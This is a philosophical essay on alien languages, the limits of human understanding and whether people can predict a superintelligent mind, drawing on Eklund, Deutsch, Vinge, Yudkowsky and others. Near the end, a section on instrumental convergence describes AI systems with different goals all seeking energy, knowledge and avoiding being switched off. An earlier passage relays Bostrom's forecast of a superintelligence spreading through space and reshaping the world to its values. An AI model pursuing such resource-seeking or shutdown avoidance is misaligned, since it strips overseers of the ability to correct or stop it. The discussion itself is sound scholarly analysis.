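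In *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, Eklund calls one language alien relative to another if it has additional kinds of expression, or additional ways of combining them, that change what kinds of meaning it can express. A strange vocabulary isn't enough, as in a language invented by Jorge Luis Borges that has no word for the moon, only a verb like "to moon", since verbs are a familiar kind of expression. Predicate logic, by contrast, is alien relative to propositional logic, though both are familiar. Propositional logic represents "Socrates is wise" by a single letter, and can only join such letters with words like "and" and "if". Predicate logic has separate symbols for Socrates and for being wise, as well as for "every" and "some", so it can show why the sentence implies that someone is wise. A language is alien without qualification if it is alien relative to every familiar language.

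Eklund borrows another illustration from the linguist Andrew Carstairs-McCarthy. A human explains to a Martian that noun phrases refer to things and combine with verb phrases to form sentences, which are true or false. The Martian assumes that sentences combine with another kind of unit to form something larger, which relates to the world in a third way, besides reference and truth. The human says that we stop at sentences, and Eklund thinks it is a good question why we do.

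According to Mahant's (2025) review of *Alien Structure*, Eklund's main argument for alien languages is that it would be a miracle if the languages we happen to know included every possible kind. This resembles Hofweber's point about the unexplained match between our minds and the world. Eklund's argument is persuasive unless our languages are already flexible enough to say anything, in which case no miracle is needed.

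Examples don't settle the question, because of what Eklund calls the disguise objection. One example is a language with only one type of word, in which "Socrates Plato" is a complete sentence. The language looks alien until someone explains that the sentence means Socrates stands in a certain relation to Plato, and then it looks like English in disguise. If nobody can explain the sentence in English, a sceptic can doubt that it means anything. This dilemma is very close to Davidson's argument. Eklund replies that the dilemma shows only how hard it is to argue for alien languages by example.

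Mahant raises the reverse problem. If very different grammars can express the same thing, one grammar might also express very different things. Aliens could then speak perfect English but mean something by it that no human does. Mahant notes that the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have suggested that AI outputs may have alien contents of this kind.

In Eklund's story, however, the explorer did learn the alien language. Even if none of our languages can express a truth, we might be able to learn another language that can. If a superior mind spoke such a language, it might do better to teach us the language than to keep trying to translate it.

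### Borrowing a word

People often talk about things they don't understand by borrowing a word from someone who does. Most people who mention quarks couldn't say what a quark is, but they are still talking about quarks because they got the word, indirectly, from physicists. The philosopher Kevin Richardson (2026) uses this practice in *How to Speak an Alien Language* to argue that there are no alien languages in Eklund's sense.

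Suppose we hear an angel use the word "flurg". We can introduce our own word, F, to refer to whatever angels use "flurg" to refer to, if anything. Similarly, we could call whoever robbed the grocery store yesterday "Pete the Robber" without knowing who did it. With F, we seem able to talk about the same thing as the angels.

Eklund foresaw this move and answered that we would still not be representing the thing as the angels do. "There are no dinosaurs" and "the number of dinosaurs is zero" are plausibly true for the same reason, but the second sentence makes numbers look like objects. So a true sentence can still be a poor guide to the structure of what it describes. In Eklund's terms, we could use F to describe alien structure, but only an alien language could present it.

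Richardson replies that we can borrow the structure too. For example, even the letter "A" could display the structure of "Socrates is wise". The crossbar could stand for Socrates and the upside-down V for being wise, and their being joined could show that Socrates is wise. So what a symbol displays depends on how people take it, not just on its shape. We can then decide that F has the same logical form as "flurg", or at least preserves whatever part of that form matters. Richardson admits that people might never manage this in practice, but he sees no reason to think it impossible in principle.

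This is the weakest step in his argument. We can check that the structures match in the case of the letter "A" because we know both of them, but with "flurg" we don't know what the parts are or how they combine. Someone who knows no Japanese can declare that "glub" has the grammar of a certain Japanese particle, but she still can't use the word in a sentence.

Richardson could answer that this limit lies in the speaker, not her language, and he thinks the real difference is in the speaker. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to understand an utterance. On one account, a person understands it if she knows, believes or perceives that it means a certain thing. Richardson calls this indirect understanding and thinks we could understand an alien language this way, since we could know that "flurg" means whatever the angels mean by it. On the other account, she has to believe or entertain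 the content herself, just as someone who hears "the cat is on the mat" thinks of the cat as being on the mat. This is direct understanding, and our minds may not be equipped to understand "flurg" this way.

He therefore redefines an alien language as one that nobody can fully and directly understand without either using cognitive resources that familiar languages don't require or using familiar resources in a fundamentally different way. His example is a language that people could understand only by forming mental images. This language would be alien if nobody needs mental images to understand English or any other familiar language. But people can form mental images, so they might be able to learn it. Other alien languages might require abilities that no human has.

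Richardson doesn't rule out ineffable facts. Words are public, so a speaker can rely on other people to connect a word to the world for her, but he thinks it is unclear whether anyone can borrow a thought in the same way. A superior mind could teach us its word for something we can't grasp. We could use the word to ask that mind questions, and repeat its answers accurately to one another, without any of us having the thought. Whether we could go further depends on what mental abilities people have or could acquire, a question Richardson leaves to future research.

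## Can people with time and tools understand whatever can be explained?

Whether people could ever follow an alien language depends on what human minds can do and learn to do. Several philosophers think that every mind's make-up sets a fixed limit on what it can understand, and that some truths are beyond ours. David Deutsch thinks that people can come to understand anything that has an explanation. Both sides agree that an unaided brain would not get far in physics, but they disagree about how much writing, mathematics, computers and other people can help.

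### Minds with a built-in range

In his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that every finite thinking system has built-in structure that determines what thoughts it can have. As Boudry and colleagues report, he concluded that there must be thoughts humans are "unequipped to think", and dismissed the idea of a mind without such bounds as incoherent. His argument doesn't depend on evolution, so it would apply to a post-human intelligence too.

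Fodor is surely right that the brain has a structure, but it is hard to tell from a structure what someone can do with it. A typewriter has a fixed set of keys, and nobody could work out from the keys which subjects its owner can write about.

In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, the linguist Noam Chomsky (2014) argues from biology instead. The genes that let us grow arms and legs also prevent us from growing wings, and an organism without such constraints would be a shapeless blob. He expects mental abilities to work the same way, so that whatever makes us good at some kinds of thinking rules out others. Rats, for example, never learn to run a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers, no matter how long they train, because they lack the concept.

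Chomsky calls the questions a species can deal with "problems" and the rest "mysteries". A mystery for rats may be a problem for us, and ants and bees navigate by instinct in ways our brains can't match. In a later statement on chomsky.info (2020), he adds that our limits should affect both the questions we can formulate and our ability to answer them.

Chomsky considers all this a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology. But the truism isn't enough to support his conclusion, because tools let people do things their biology alone doesn't. People can't grow wings, but they can fly in aeroplanes, and Chomsky himself notes that we can sometimes duplicate the navigation of ants and bees with instruments.

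Colin McGinn gives the most exact version of the idea. He defines a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property if the procedures it uses to form concepts can't give it a grasp of that property. His main example is the link between brain and consciousness. He thinks people understand things by breaking them into simple parts and finding the laws by which the parts combine, as when someone explains a clock by its gears. In his view, conscious states don't arise from parts of the brain in this way, so we will never find the correct theory, although it involves nothing supernatural.

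In *Too Hard for Our Kind of Mind*, a review of McGinn's work in the London Review of Books, Fodor describes the view that we either aren't smart enough for the problem or are "smart in the wrong way", which he says may amount to the same thing. For people with time and tools, the two are very different. A century and a good computer might let someone who isn't smart enough catch up, but they wouldn't help someone whose mind forms the wrong sort of concepts.

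### What Newton gave up

Chomsky also cites evidence from history. Galileo, Descartes and their contemporaries thought of the world as a machine whose parts push one another. They counted a theory as intelligible only if a craftsman could, in principle, build what it described. Newton's gravity failed this test because it acts between bodies that don't touch. Newton called such action absurd, and he spent the rest of his life looking for a way to avoid it.

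Later physicists stopped worrying about this. According to Chomsky, they quietly lowered their aim from making the world intelligible to finding intelligible theories about it. Boudry and colleagues interpret similar history more hopefully, pointing out that experts in general relativity develop some intuitive feel for curved space-time after years of working with it.

Chomsky could fairly answer that getting used to something is different from understanding it. But physicists did more than get used to gravity. In Einstein's theory, the Sun curves the space-time around it, and a planet responds to the curvature at its own location, so nothing has to act across empty space. Solving Newton's puzzle took more than two centuries and a kind of geometry that Newton didn't have. The theory still fails Galileo's test, because no craftsman could build curved space-time, but that test relied on a wrong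 guess about what the world is like.

One of Chomsky's own examples supports the same conclusion. In 1927 Bertrand Russell wrote that nobody could yet reduce the laws of chemistry to those of physics. The obstacle was the physics of the time, and scientists unified the two subjects after quantum theory replaced it. Anyone who took the failure as a sign of a limit in the human mind would have been wrong.

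Quantum theory now attracts the same complaint. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* says that physicists accept the theory because it works, not because it makes sense. Deutsch thinks it makes perfect sense if a particle takes every path open to it, each in a different universe, but the article says very few other physicists find this explanation compelling. Even so, physicists who argue over what a theory means are in a much better position than a rat in a prime-number maze.

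### Mathematics in the form of speech

The most radical pessimist is David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute. In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, Wolpert (2022) begins by arguing that because brains use a great deal of energy for their weight, natural selection should have left us with little more brainpower than our ancestors needed. If fully understanding reality requires an ability that didn't help them survive on the savannah, we probably don't have it.

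He adds a statistical argument, which he admits is crude. Billions of species have lived on Earth, and every other species has clearly been unable to understand reality fully, since none could even understand human science. Under Laplace's law of succession, something that has happened in all of *n* cases has a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of happening in the next. With a billion species, this gives humans about a one-in-a-billion chance of being the exception.

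But someone could have done the same calculation before humans existed, to find the probability that the next species would be unable to do physics. The result would have been almost certain, and humans would have proved it wrong. The other species are also a poor sample, because Wolpert judges them deficient on the grounds that they fail to understand what we understand.

Wolpert's more original argument is about the form of mathematics, in which physicists express their theories. Every mathematical statement, such as "1 + 1 = 2", is a finite string of symbols from a finite set, and a proof is a finite sequence of such statements. Human language has the same form, and Wolpert thinks it developed largely for talking around the campfire. It would be very lucky if a tool made for conversation could also describe all of reality. An ant might likewise find that it could describe its whole world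 in scent trails.

Wolpert grants that tools and culture have greatly enlarged our original abilities, but he doubts that they have added any new kinds of ability. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, doesn't even know what a question is, and Wolpert asks whether we lack something equally basic. He tries to imagine mathematics with infinitely long proofs, or with proofs whose statements are as densely packed as the points on a line. Mathematicians do study some infinitely long sentences, but they describe them in ordinary finite textbooks, so Wolpert thinks they can only refer to such structures from outside.

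However, a short description may be enough for us to understand something we can't write out in full. Nobody can write out all the digits of π, but mathematicians can define it in one line and prove that it isn't a fraction. Vlerick (2017), in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, distinguishes constraints on how we represent the world from limits on which parts of it we can represent, and accuses the pessimists of confusing the two. A map printed only in black ink can still show where the lakes are, and mathematics made of finite strings can describe infinite things.

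Vlerick's distinction doesn't prove that finite strings can describe everything, so Wolpert may still be right. Wolpert notes that his own essay is a finite string of symbols, so by its own argument it may leave out something that would refute it. He replies that a mere possibility is no reason to reject an argument. Mathematicians, after all, trust their theorems even though Gödel showed that no consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency. This is a reasonable answer, but his opponents can likewise say that the mere possibility that our language leaves something out is no reason to believe that it does.

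### A brain with a notebook

Boudry and colleagues think the pessimists are wrong to judge human understanding by what one person can do without tools. People can't see ultraviolet light or hear ultrasound unaided, but instruments convert both into something they can perceive. In the same way, climate scientists can't keep track of the whole atmosphere in their heads, so they use equations and computers. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientific community does.

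Vlerick sorts these aids into other people, systems such as logic and mathematics, and physical devices such as notebooks and telescopes. They are especially powerful because people can combine them. An astronomer can feed a telescope's images into a computer, analyse them statistically, and send the results to a colleague for criticism.

People can build on metaphors too. Newton explained the orbit of a planet by imagining a cannonball fired from a high mountain. Once people were comfortable with orbiting planets, the physicist Ernest Rutherford could use the solar system to explain the atom. His model was wrong in important ways, but physics students still learn it as a step towards a better one.

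Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens find an ape whose brain evolved to deal with medium-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity, and report that it will never understand curved space-time. Human biology has changed little since then, so the aliens would have described our brains correctly. Their prediction would still have been wrong, because they couldn't have known which tools we would invent.

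The paper concludes that anyone who calls a problem a permanent mystery must show that no possible combination of tools, including future ones, would bring us closer to solving it. McGinn would therefore need to understand consciousness, the human mind and why the two don't fit together, but by his own theory he can't know that much about consciousness. Daniel Dennett adds, in a debate described by The Conversation, that a dog will never even understand the question of whether there is a largest prime number. McGinn's mystery is supposed to be a question that we understand perfectly well but can never answer.

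This is a fair demand to make of McGinn, who names a particular problem and says that nobody will ever solve it. Rees says only that some aspects of reality may be beyond us, so he doesn't have to show which. Someone who claimed that every problem can be solved with some combination of tools would have as much to prove as McGinn does. Boudry and colleagues accept that some areas of reality may never be fully understood, but consider it premature to say that any particular area never will be.

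The record of past successes is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a list of things people have understood can't include anything they haven't. A tool can help only if it presents its result in a form that a brain can use. An ultraviolet camera works because the pattern it detects can also be shown in visible colours. Davidson and Eklund argued about whether every concept has a human equivalent in this way.

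### The argument from universal computers

If Deutsch's argument works, there would be no need to test tools one by one. The argument relies on a discovery about computers that the mathematician Alan Turing made in the 1930s. Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, one at a time, by following simple rules such as "if you see a 1, erase it and move left". He found that one such machine could do the work of all the others, given the right instructions on its tape.

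Such a machine is called universal. Apart from its limited memory, a laptop is universal, which is why it can play chess, calculate wages or imitate an old games console with different circuits. A faster computer finishes sooner, and one with more memory can take on bigger jobs, but neither can compute anything that a slow universal machine couldn't compute with enough time and memory.

Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, applies this to minds. He rejects the worry that artificial minds might become so good at thinking that we would be like insects to them. *The Beginning of Infinity*, his 2011 book, makes a similar case against Rees's chimpanzee, in passages quoted in an online discussion, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

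1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory.
3. Human brains are universal computers.
4. So a human can carry out any computation that takes place in a superior mind, except where speed or memory runs out.
5. Technology can make up for differences in speed and memory.
6. So a human can think anything that a superior mind can think.
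7. So if anyone can understand something, humans can too.

Deutsch calls a being that can understand whatever can be explained a universal explainer, and he holds that no mind could differ from one in kind. In an interview with Naval (2024) for *The Deutsch Files II*, he says visitors from Alpha Centauri could have faster computers with more memory than ours, "but that's it".

He regards universality as a claim about physics as well as mathematics. If current physics is right, a universal computer can simulate any physical object, including an alien's brain. This is a good reply to Wolpert, because even if the alien's thoughts took a form that no human language shares, someone could still describe everything its brain did in finite strings of symbols.

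Deutsch also has a shorter argument. If a superior mind could understand things that we couldn't understand even with unlimited speed and memory, he thinks the world would not be explicable. He thinks believing this would be no better than believing in Persephone, the goddess whose yearly journey to the underworld was the ancient Greeks' explanation for winter.

But an explanation can exist even if some minds can't understand it. No chimpanzee will ever understand quantum theory, and this doesn't make quantum theory supernatural. McGinn thinks consciousness likewise has a natural explanation that humans can't understand. Explanations beyond our reach could still be relevant to us. Wolpert suggests that a better mind might be able to explain things we now attribute to chance, such as the outcome of a quantum measurement.

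### Computing without understanding

The weak point in Deutsch's main argument is step 6, which treats carrying out a computation as the same as thinking the thought. In the essay that Confluence republished, Rees grants Deutsch that any process is computable, but denies that computing something is an "insightful comprehension of it".

Rees's example is the Mandelbrot set. To test whether a number *c* belongs to it, you start with 0, square it and add *c*, then keep doing the same to each result. The number is in the set if the results never grow without limit. If *c* is 1, the results are 1, 2, 5, 26 and so on, growing forever, so 1 isn't in the set. If *c* is −1, the results alternate between −1 and 0, so −1 is in it. Doing the same with complex numbers, which fill a plane, gives a shape whose edge has new detail at every magnification. Rees says that anyone who has learned a little geometry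 can picture a circle from its equation, but nobody could picture this shape from its rule.

The example shows that a person can follow a rule perfectly without understanding what it produces, but not that anything is beyond our understanding. Being unable to picture the set is a failure of intuitive grasp, as with the tesseract, and a modest computer can draw it.

Deutsch accepts that these are different. In an earlier book, *The Fabric of Reality*, he points out that nobody could memorize all the data on the motions of the planets, but that many astronomers understand those motions because they have the right concepts and theories. Rees similarly says that scientists understand waves through ideas such as turbulence, and that we wouldn't learn what we want to know from a computer that tracked every atom in a breaking wave. If understanding depends on having the right concepts, Deutsch needs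 to show that people can arrive at every concept they might need, and he can't show this from the universality of computers.

Suppose a superior mind has a thought that takes 10¹⁵ elementary steps, and a woman tries to reproduce it with pencil and paper at one step a second. A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so she would need about 32 million years, working without sleep. A machine that performs 10¹⁵ steps a second would complete the same steps in one second.

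If she recruits a billion helpers and the steps can be shared out evenly, they finish in 12 days. Each helper follows a million instructions like "if box 7 contains a 1, write a 0 in box 8", and can do this without any idea what the thought is about. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point by imagining a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rule book. The man doesn't understand Chinese, even if, as some people reply, he and the book together do.

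Deutsch could say that people are more than clerks. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he believes that people create knowledge by guessing explanations and criticizing the guesses, and that every thinking being must do it in fundamentally the same way. The woman could study what she had written down, guess what it was about and test her guess. This is a more plausible way to reach understanding than copying out the steps, but the argument then depends on a second kind of universality, the ability to find any explanation.

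Deutsch offers much less support for this second kind. In the quoted passages, he calls it a "guess" that every true artificial intelligence would be a general-purpose explainer, and only tentatively assumes that the abilities involved all come together. He also says that being a universal computer isn't enough to make something an explainer. In 2019, when every laptop was already universal, he wrote that no computer program to date had any idea what it was doing.

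DragonGod, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, defends a similar view, that humans are universal learners and that no higher kind of mind is possible. In the discussion, a critic asked at what IQ universality begins, and whether someone with an IQ of 70, 80 or 90 has it. The critic argued that if there is no sharp boundary, some minds might be more universal than the cleverest human. That doesn't follow, because a quality can come in degrees and still have a maximum, as the fullness of a glass does. But DragonGod still needs evidence that humans are at the maximum and not just close to it.

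Step 5 also has a problem. A contributor to the discussion of Deutsch's book expects that a future self could understand anything if better hardware were gradually built into the brain. But that future self might be unable to explain it to the present one, just as an adult couldn't explain the uses of group theory in semiconductor physics to a child in kindergarten. A person who had a vastly enlarged memory and thought a million times faster would be a post-human intelligence. Deutsch may be right that people could understand everything such a mind understands, but they might have to become such minds first.

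### Weaker and stronger machines

Yampolskiy also uses the theory of computation, but to argue that we could not understand a superintelligence. His argument relies on the Chomsky hierarchy, named after the same Noam Chomsky, which ranks simple machines by the patterns they can recognize in a row of symbols. Each machine in the table can do everything the ones above it can, and more.

| Machine | Memory | Example of what it can check |
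|---|---|---|
| Finite automaton | A fixed number of internal states | Whether the number of *a*s is even |
| Pushdown automaton | A stack of symbols, of which it can read only the top one | Whether a run of *a*s is followed by equally many *b*s |
| Linear-bounded automaton | Workspace in proportion to the length of the row | Whether equal runs of *a*s, *b*s and *c*s follow one another |
| Turing machine | An unlimited tape | That a program eventually stops, if it does |

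A finite automaton with ten states, for example, can't keep count of a long enough run of *a*s, whatever its rules. Yampolskiy thinks people would fail in the same way to understand some of a superintelligence's explanations. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory, and he imagines a machine that can hold a trillion.

However, the ranking depends on how much memory a machine has and how it can use that memory, and people can add to theirs. Someone who makes a pencil mark for every *a* and crosses one out for every *b* doesn't lose count. A device with a fixed set of rules becomes a Turing machine once it can read and write on an unlimited tape, so a person with an endless supply of notebooks belongs in the bottom row of the table. Any superintelligence people could build would have a finite memory, and unless it could add to that memory, it would strictly belong in the top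 row. Yampolskiy more or less concedes this when he says that people and superintelligent machines would be in the same class if people had infinite time.

The remaining claim is about what people can understand in practice, and notebooks are only a partial answer to it. A person who stores a trillion items on paper can look up any one of them, but reading them all would take as long as reading the trillion-step proof. Someone who can see only a few items at a time may never notice a pattern that runs through all of them. A computer can search for the pattern, but it helps if somebody has an idea of what to look for.

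Wolpert describes machines that would come below the last row of the table. No ordinary program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. A computer connected to an "oracle", an imaginary device that always answers this question correctly, could solve problems that no ordinary computer can. It would need a stronger oracle to answer the same question about machines like itself, and so on without end.

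A mind with an oracle would differ from ours in kind. But nobody knows of anything in nature that could serve as one, and Deutsch thinks our best physics rules it out. Even if such a mind existed, we would understand what it meant by "this program never stops", though we might not be able to check whether it was right.

Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, under which any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. He treats a machine's decisions as mathematical conjectures and its explanations as proofs, and infers that some decisions have no explanation. But if there is no proof, the machine doesn't have one either, so this limit would apply to the machine as much as to us.

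### No known wall, and a very long way to go

The pessimists' best argument is that nothing guarantees that human minds can form every concept they might need, and Deutsch can't derive such a guarantee from facts about computers. His best argument is that, if current physics is right, people with enough time and paper could reproduce any kind of computation that a superior mind could run on. There may therefore be no barrier in principle between us and anything such a mind understands, though nobody has either found a barrier or ruled one out.

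The practical barriers are much more certain. Boudry and colleagues expect that if science does reach its limits, each step will take more effort than the last, though no step will be impossible. They allow that eventually only a few people, or nobody, might understand some theories. For the woman with her pencil, a task that takes 32 million years is impossible in practice. One participant in the LessWrong discussion similarly argued that whether humans could understand a machine's thought in a billion years makes no practical difference to how dangerous the machine is.

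Vlerick also suggests that alien scientists could represent the world in ways unintelligible to us, even if we could represent every part of it they knew about. For instance, they might predict eclipses by a method no human could learn, while our astronomers got the same dates from the theory of gravity. We could then understand everything a superior mind knew about eclipses and still have no idea how it thought about them.

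## Can we predict a mind we cannot understand?

People can sometimes predict what a mind will do without understanding how it thinks. Our astronomers could predict the date that Vlerick's alien scientists would announce for the next eclipse, because they know what the aliens are trying to work out and can find the answer themselves. Vernor Vinge doubted that people could make many such predictions once minds greater than ours arrived.

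### The opaque wall

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. The intelligence might be a computer, a network that "wakes up", a person closely linked to a machine, or a product of biology. Vinge expected such minds to speed up progress, as in Good's intelligence explosion. He compared this to the rise of humans, who can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He called the event a singularity, borrowing the term for a point where a simple model breaks down, because he expected our models of human affairs to break down at that point.

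Vinge had met the problem as a novelist. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* opens with him recalling his attempt to write a story similar to one about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In his 1993 essay, Vinge reported that other science-fiction writers were having the same problem, and with stories set closer and closer to the present.

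But a forecaster can manage with much less than a novelist, who has to supply a character's actual words and plans. A dog that has no idea what a job is may still know roughly when its owner will come home from work. Vinge himself made quite a few forecasts about what would follow the Singularity. He expected the new minds to communicate far faster than speech allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to keep human-level machines for humbler work.

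Vinge thought the wall was due to "strong superhumanity". A mind like ours that merely ran faster would be only weakly superhuman. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would arrive at any human insight. This is a good reason to think that speed alone doesn't produce greater insight, but it doesn't show whether anyone could predict what a mind superior to the dog's would do.

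### What Vinge's critics thought they could see

Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on the idea in 1998 and that 13 did. Vinge noticed that they objected most often to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. In earlier conversations, people had usually doubted that anyone could build even a human-level machine.

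In *Singularity and Predictability*, a comment Yampolskiy quotes at length, Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He thought that if several such minds competed, we could use economics to predict some of their behaviour. People would build the first ones, so they could influence what those minds valued. A mind with very advanced technology could make the world fit its values, so anyone who knew those values would know a good deal about the future. Bostrom imagined a fairly short list of plausible values, each leading the world towards a different final state.

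The forecast from values is the most informative of these and also the least reliable. It assumes the builders succeed in giving the mind the values they intend. Even if they do, as Bostrom acknowledged, it might be hard to work out what a world that maximised some value would contain. For example, nobody now knows what arrangement of matter would produce the most pleasure in total.

Bostrom also pointed out that if Vinge were strictly right, nobody would have a reason to try to make the arrival of superintelligence go well, because nobody could tell what effect their efforts would have. This consequence is uncomfortable, but it doesn't show that Vinge was wrong.

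The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested starting with what the laws of physics rule out. For example, even an arbitrarily clever mind shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Such forecasts are useful because they hold regardless of what the mind wants.

Physics also limits what a superior mind could predict. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, the research group AI Impacts calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, enough to turn an atom-sized error into a disk-sized one. Nobody can measure the ball's starting position to within less than an atom's width, so we can predict that a superintelligence will be unable to predict the thirteenth bounce. It might still be an excellent player, since the flippers let a player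 correct the ball's course.

All this depends on our physics being right. Yampolskiy quotes a reply from Arbital: why should we be the first generation to know the true laws of the universe? People in the tenth century couldn't have imagined everything people did in the twentieth, though they had the same kind of brain.

Hanson objected that humans can think abstractly and already know a lot about minds. He thought our view of the future fades gradually rather than ending abruptly, and he complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for people who might otherwise have thought harder. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a milder view increasingly plausible. In that view, the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, but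 its unconscious work would give it extraordinarily good intuition.

Vinge restated his position to say that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, found little to object to in this and turned to how fast the changes would come. The restated claim is plausible but much weaker than the claim that the future is opaque, because it allows for partial understanding.

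### Sure of the winner, unsure of the moves

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is better at chess than an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves. If he had to guess either man's next move, he would name the best one he could find, whichever man was playing. His belief that Kasparov is better therefore affects only his prediction of who will win, not his guesses about moves.

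His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict a single turn, but he confidently expects to arrive. To expect this, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, can plan a route and knows the roads. He doesn't need to know where the journey starts.

One reader commented that this isn't mysterious, because a thermostat works the same way. If someone sets it to 20°C, nobody can say exactly when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. But the temperature is easy to forecast, because the thermostat turns the heating on whenever the room gets too cold. The comparison suggests that we can forecast a result without understanding the mind that produces it, provided we have evidence that something is steering towards that result and can reach it.

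Contributors to Arbital use an imaginary chess program to show how odd our beliefs about a stronger player are. Suppose you are playing Deep Blue, and on each turn you write down how likely you think each of its legal moves is. The imaginary program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but you expect to do much better against RandomBlue. If RandomBlue plays a move you thought unlikely, it is probably a blunder, whereas an unlikely move from Deep Blue probably means that you missed something and are in more trouble than you realised.

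As a program gets more intelligent, we become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their outcome. This state of mind is called "Vingean uncertainty".

Chess ratings put numbers on that confidence. Under the system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, if your opponent's rating is *d* points above yours, the number of points you can expect per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)),

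where a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If *d* is 800, then 10^(800/400) is 100, and your expected score is 1/101.

| Opponent's lead in rating points | Your expected points per game |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.24 |
| 400 | 0.09 |
| 800 | 0.01 |

A player rated 800 points below her opponent can expect about one point from a hundred games, which might be one win or two draws. So if she predicts a loss before each game, she can expect to be right at least 98 times. But if she can guess each of her opponent's moves correctly half the time, her chance of guessing all 40 in a 40-move game is one in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

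When the rating gap is smaller, the result is much less certain. Deep Blue beat Kasparov only 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, according to *Chess and Informatics*. Taken at face value, that score corresponds to a lead of about 58 rating points. Anyone could have predicted that the machine would try to win, but not that it would succeed. The formula requires no insight into how a player thinks, but it does require ratings, which come from the results of earlier games.

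### What Yampolskiy's proof leaves open

Yampolskiy offers a short proof that nobody can predict everything a superintelligence will do, even if they know its final goals. Suppose a person could accurately predict its decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition must be false.

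A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objected that someone might be able to predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program on paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. At one position a second, a person with a pencil would need more than 1,100 years to reproduce three minutes of its search, and finding the right move this way wouldn't make that person as good a player. Someone with a second computer running the same program could predict the move far sooner, without knowing how to play chess.

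So the proof applies only to someone who has to predict by unaided thinking, and in time for the prediction to be useful. This is a serious limit in practice but, as with the trillion-step proof, not a limit in principle.

The conclusion of *Unpredictability of AI* is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. Nobody can predict *every* decision, but a beginner can often predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen. Yampolskiy accepts that people can predict better than chance and can often forecast a system's overall behaviour without knowing the steps, as they do with physical processes made of countless atoms. He infers that AI will never be 100 per cent safe but that people can make it safer, which is also true of bridges.

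He also suggests, as a rough rule, that a mind will surprise us in proportion to how much smarter it is than we are. This rule fails in simple games. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that even a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. A program less capable than people overall can also surprise them by finding solutions where they find it hard to search. A surprising move is therefore weak evidence of a superior mind unless it also works.

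### Why other minds might resemble ours

So far, forecasts of what a mind will achieve have relied on knowing what it wants. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that we could expect intelligent aliens to think somewhat as we do, because every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. An alien that can't do everything at once has to break hard problems into simpler ones and plan a task in outline before filling in the details. It needs to remember how it solved earlier problems, or it will waste time solving them again. It also needs a way to decide how to use its resources, and symbols for objects and causes so that it can work out how things change.

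Minsky's second argument is that useful simple ideas are rare. He and his student Daniel Bobrow examined the simplest Turing machines, one after another. Of the first few thousand, nearly all stopped, erased their data or repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all did a kind of counting. Minsky concluded that any mind that explores simple processes will eventually discover arithmetic, because no other idea does the same job as simply.

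This is a good reason to expect aliens to have arithmetic. It is weaker evidence about our more complicated ideas, because the number of possible machines grows enormously with their complexity, and a search of the simplest few thousand can't show whether those ideas have alternatives.

The argument from limited resources has a similar weakness, because minds can have very different limits. A machine that can hold a trillion items in memory may divide problems into parts, as we do, but a part small enough for the machine could be far too big for us. And if Minsky is right, the inhabitants of Eklund's planet, whose language has no nouns or verbs, must have something that serves the same function as our symbols for objects and causes, but we could predict that it exists and still be unable to recognise it.

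### Different goals, similar means

Limited resources also give minds with very different goals a reason to want some of the same things. Suppose one machine wants to calculate as many digits of π as possible, and another wants to cover the deserts with forest. Both need energy and materials, both will do better if they know more, and both will probably fail if someone switches them off. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence. It explains why people could recognise the pipes and cables of the alien machine described earlier without knowing what it was for. Arbital concludes that we may sometimes be surer of a mind's methods than of its goals.

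Yampolskiy goes further and claims that all these shared aims reduce to a single drive to become as intelligent as possible. That seems too strong, because a machine whose only goal is to get a draw at noughts and crosses can already do that and would gain nothing from more intelligence.

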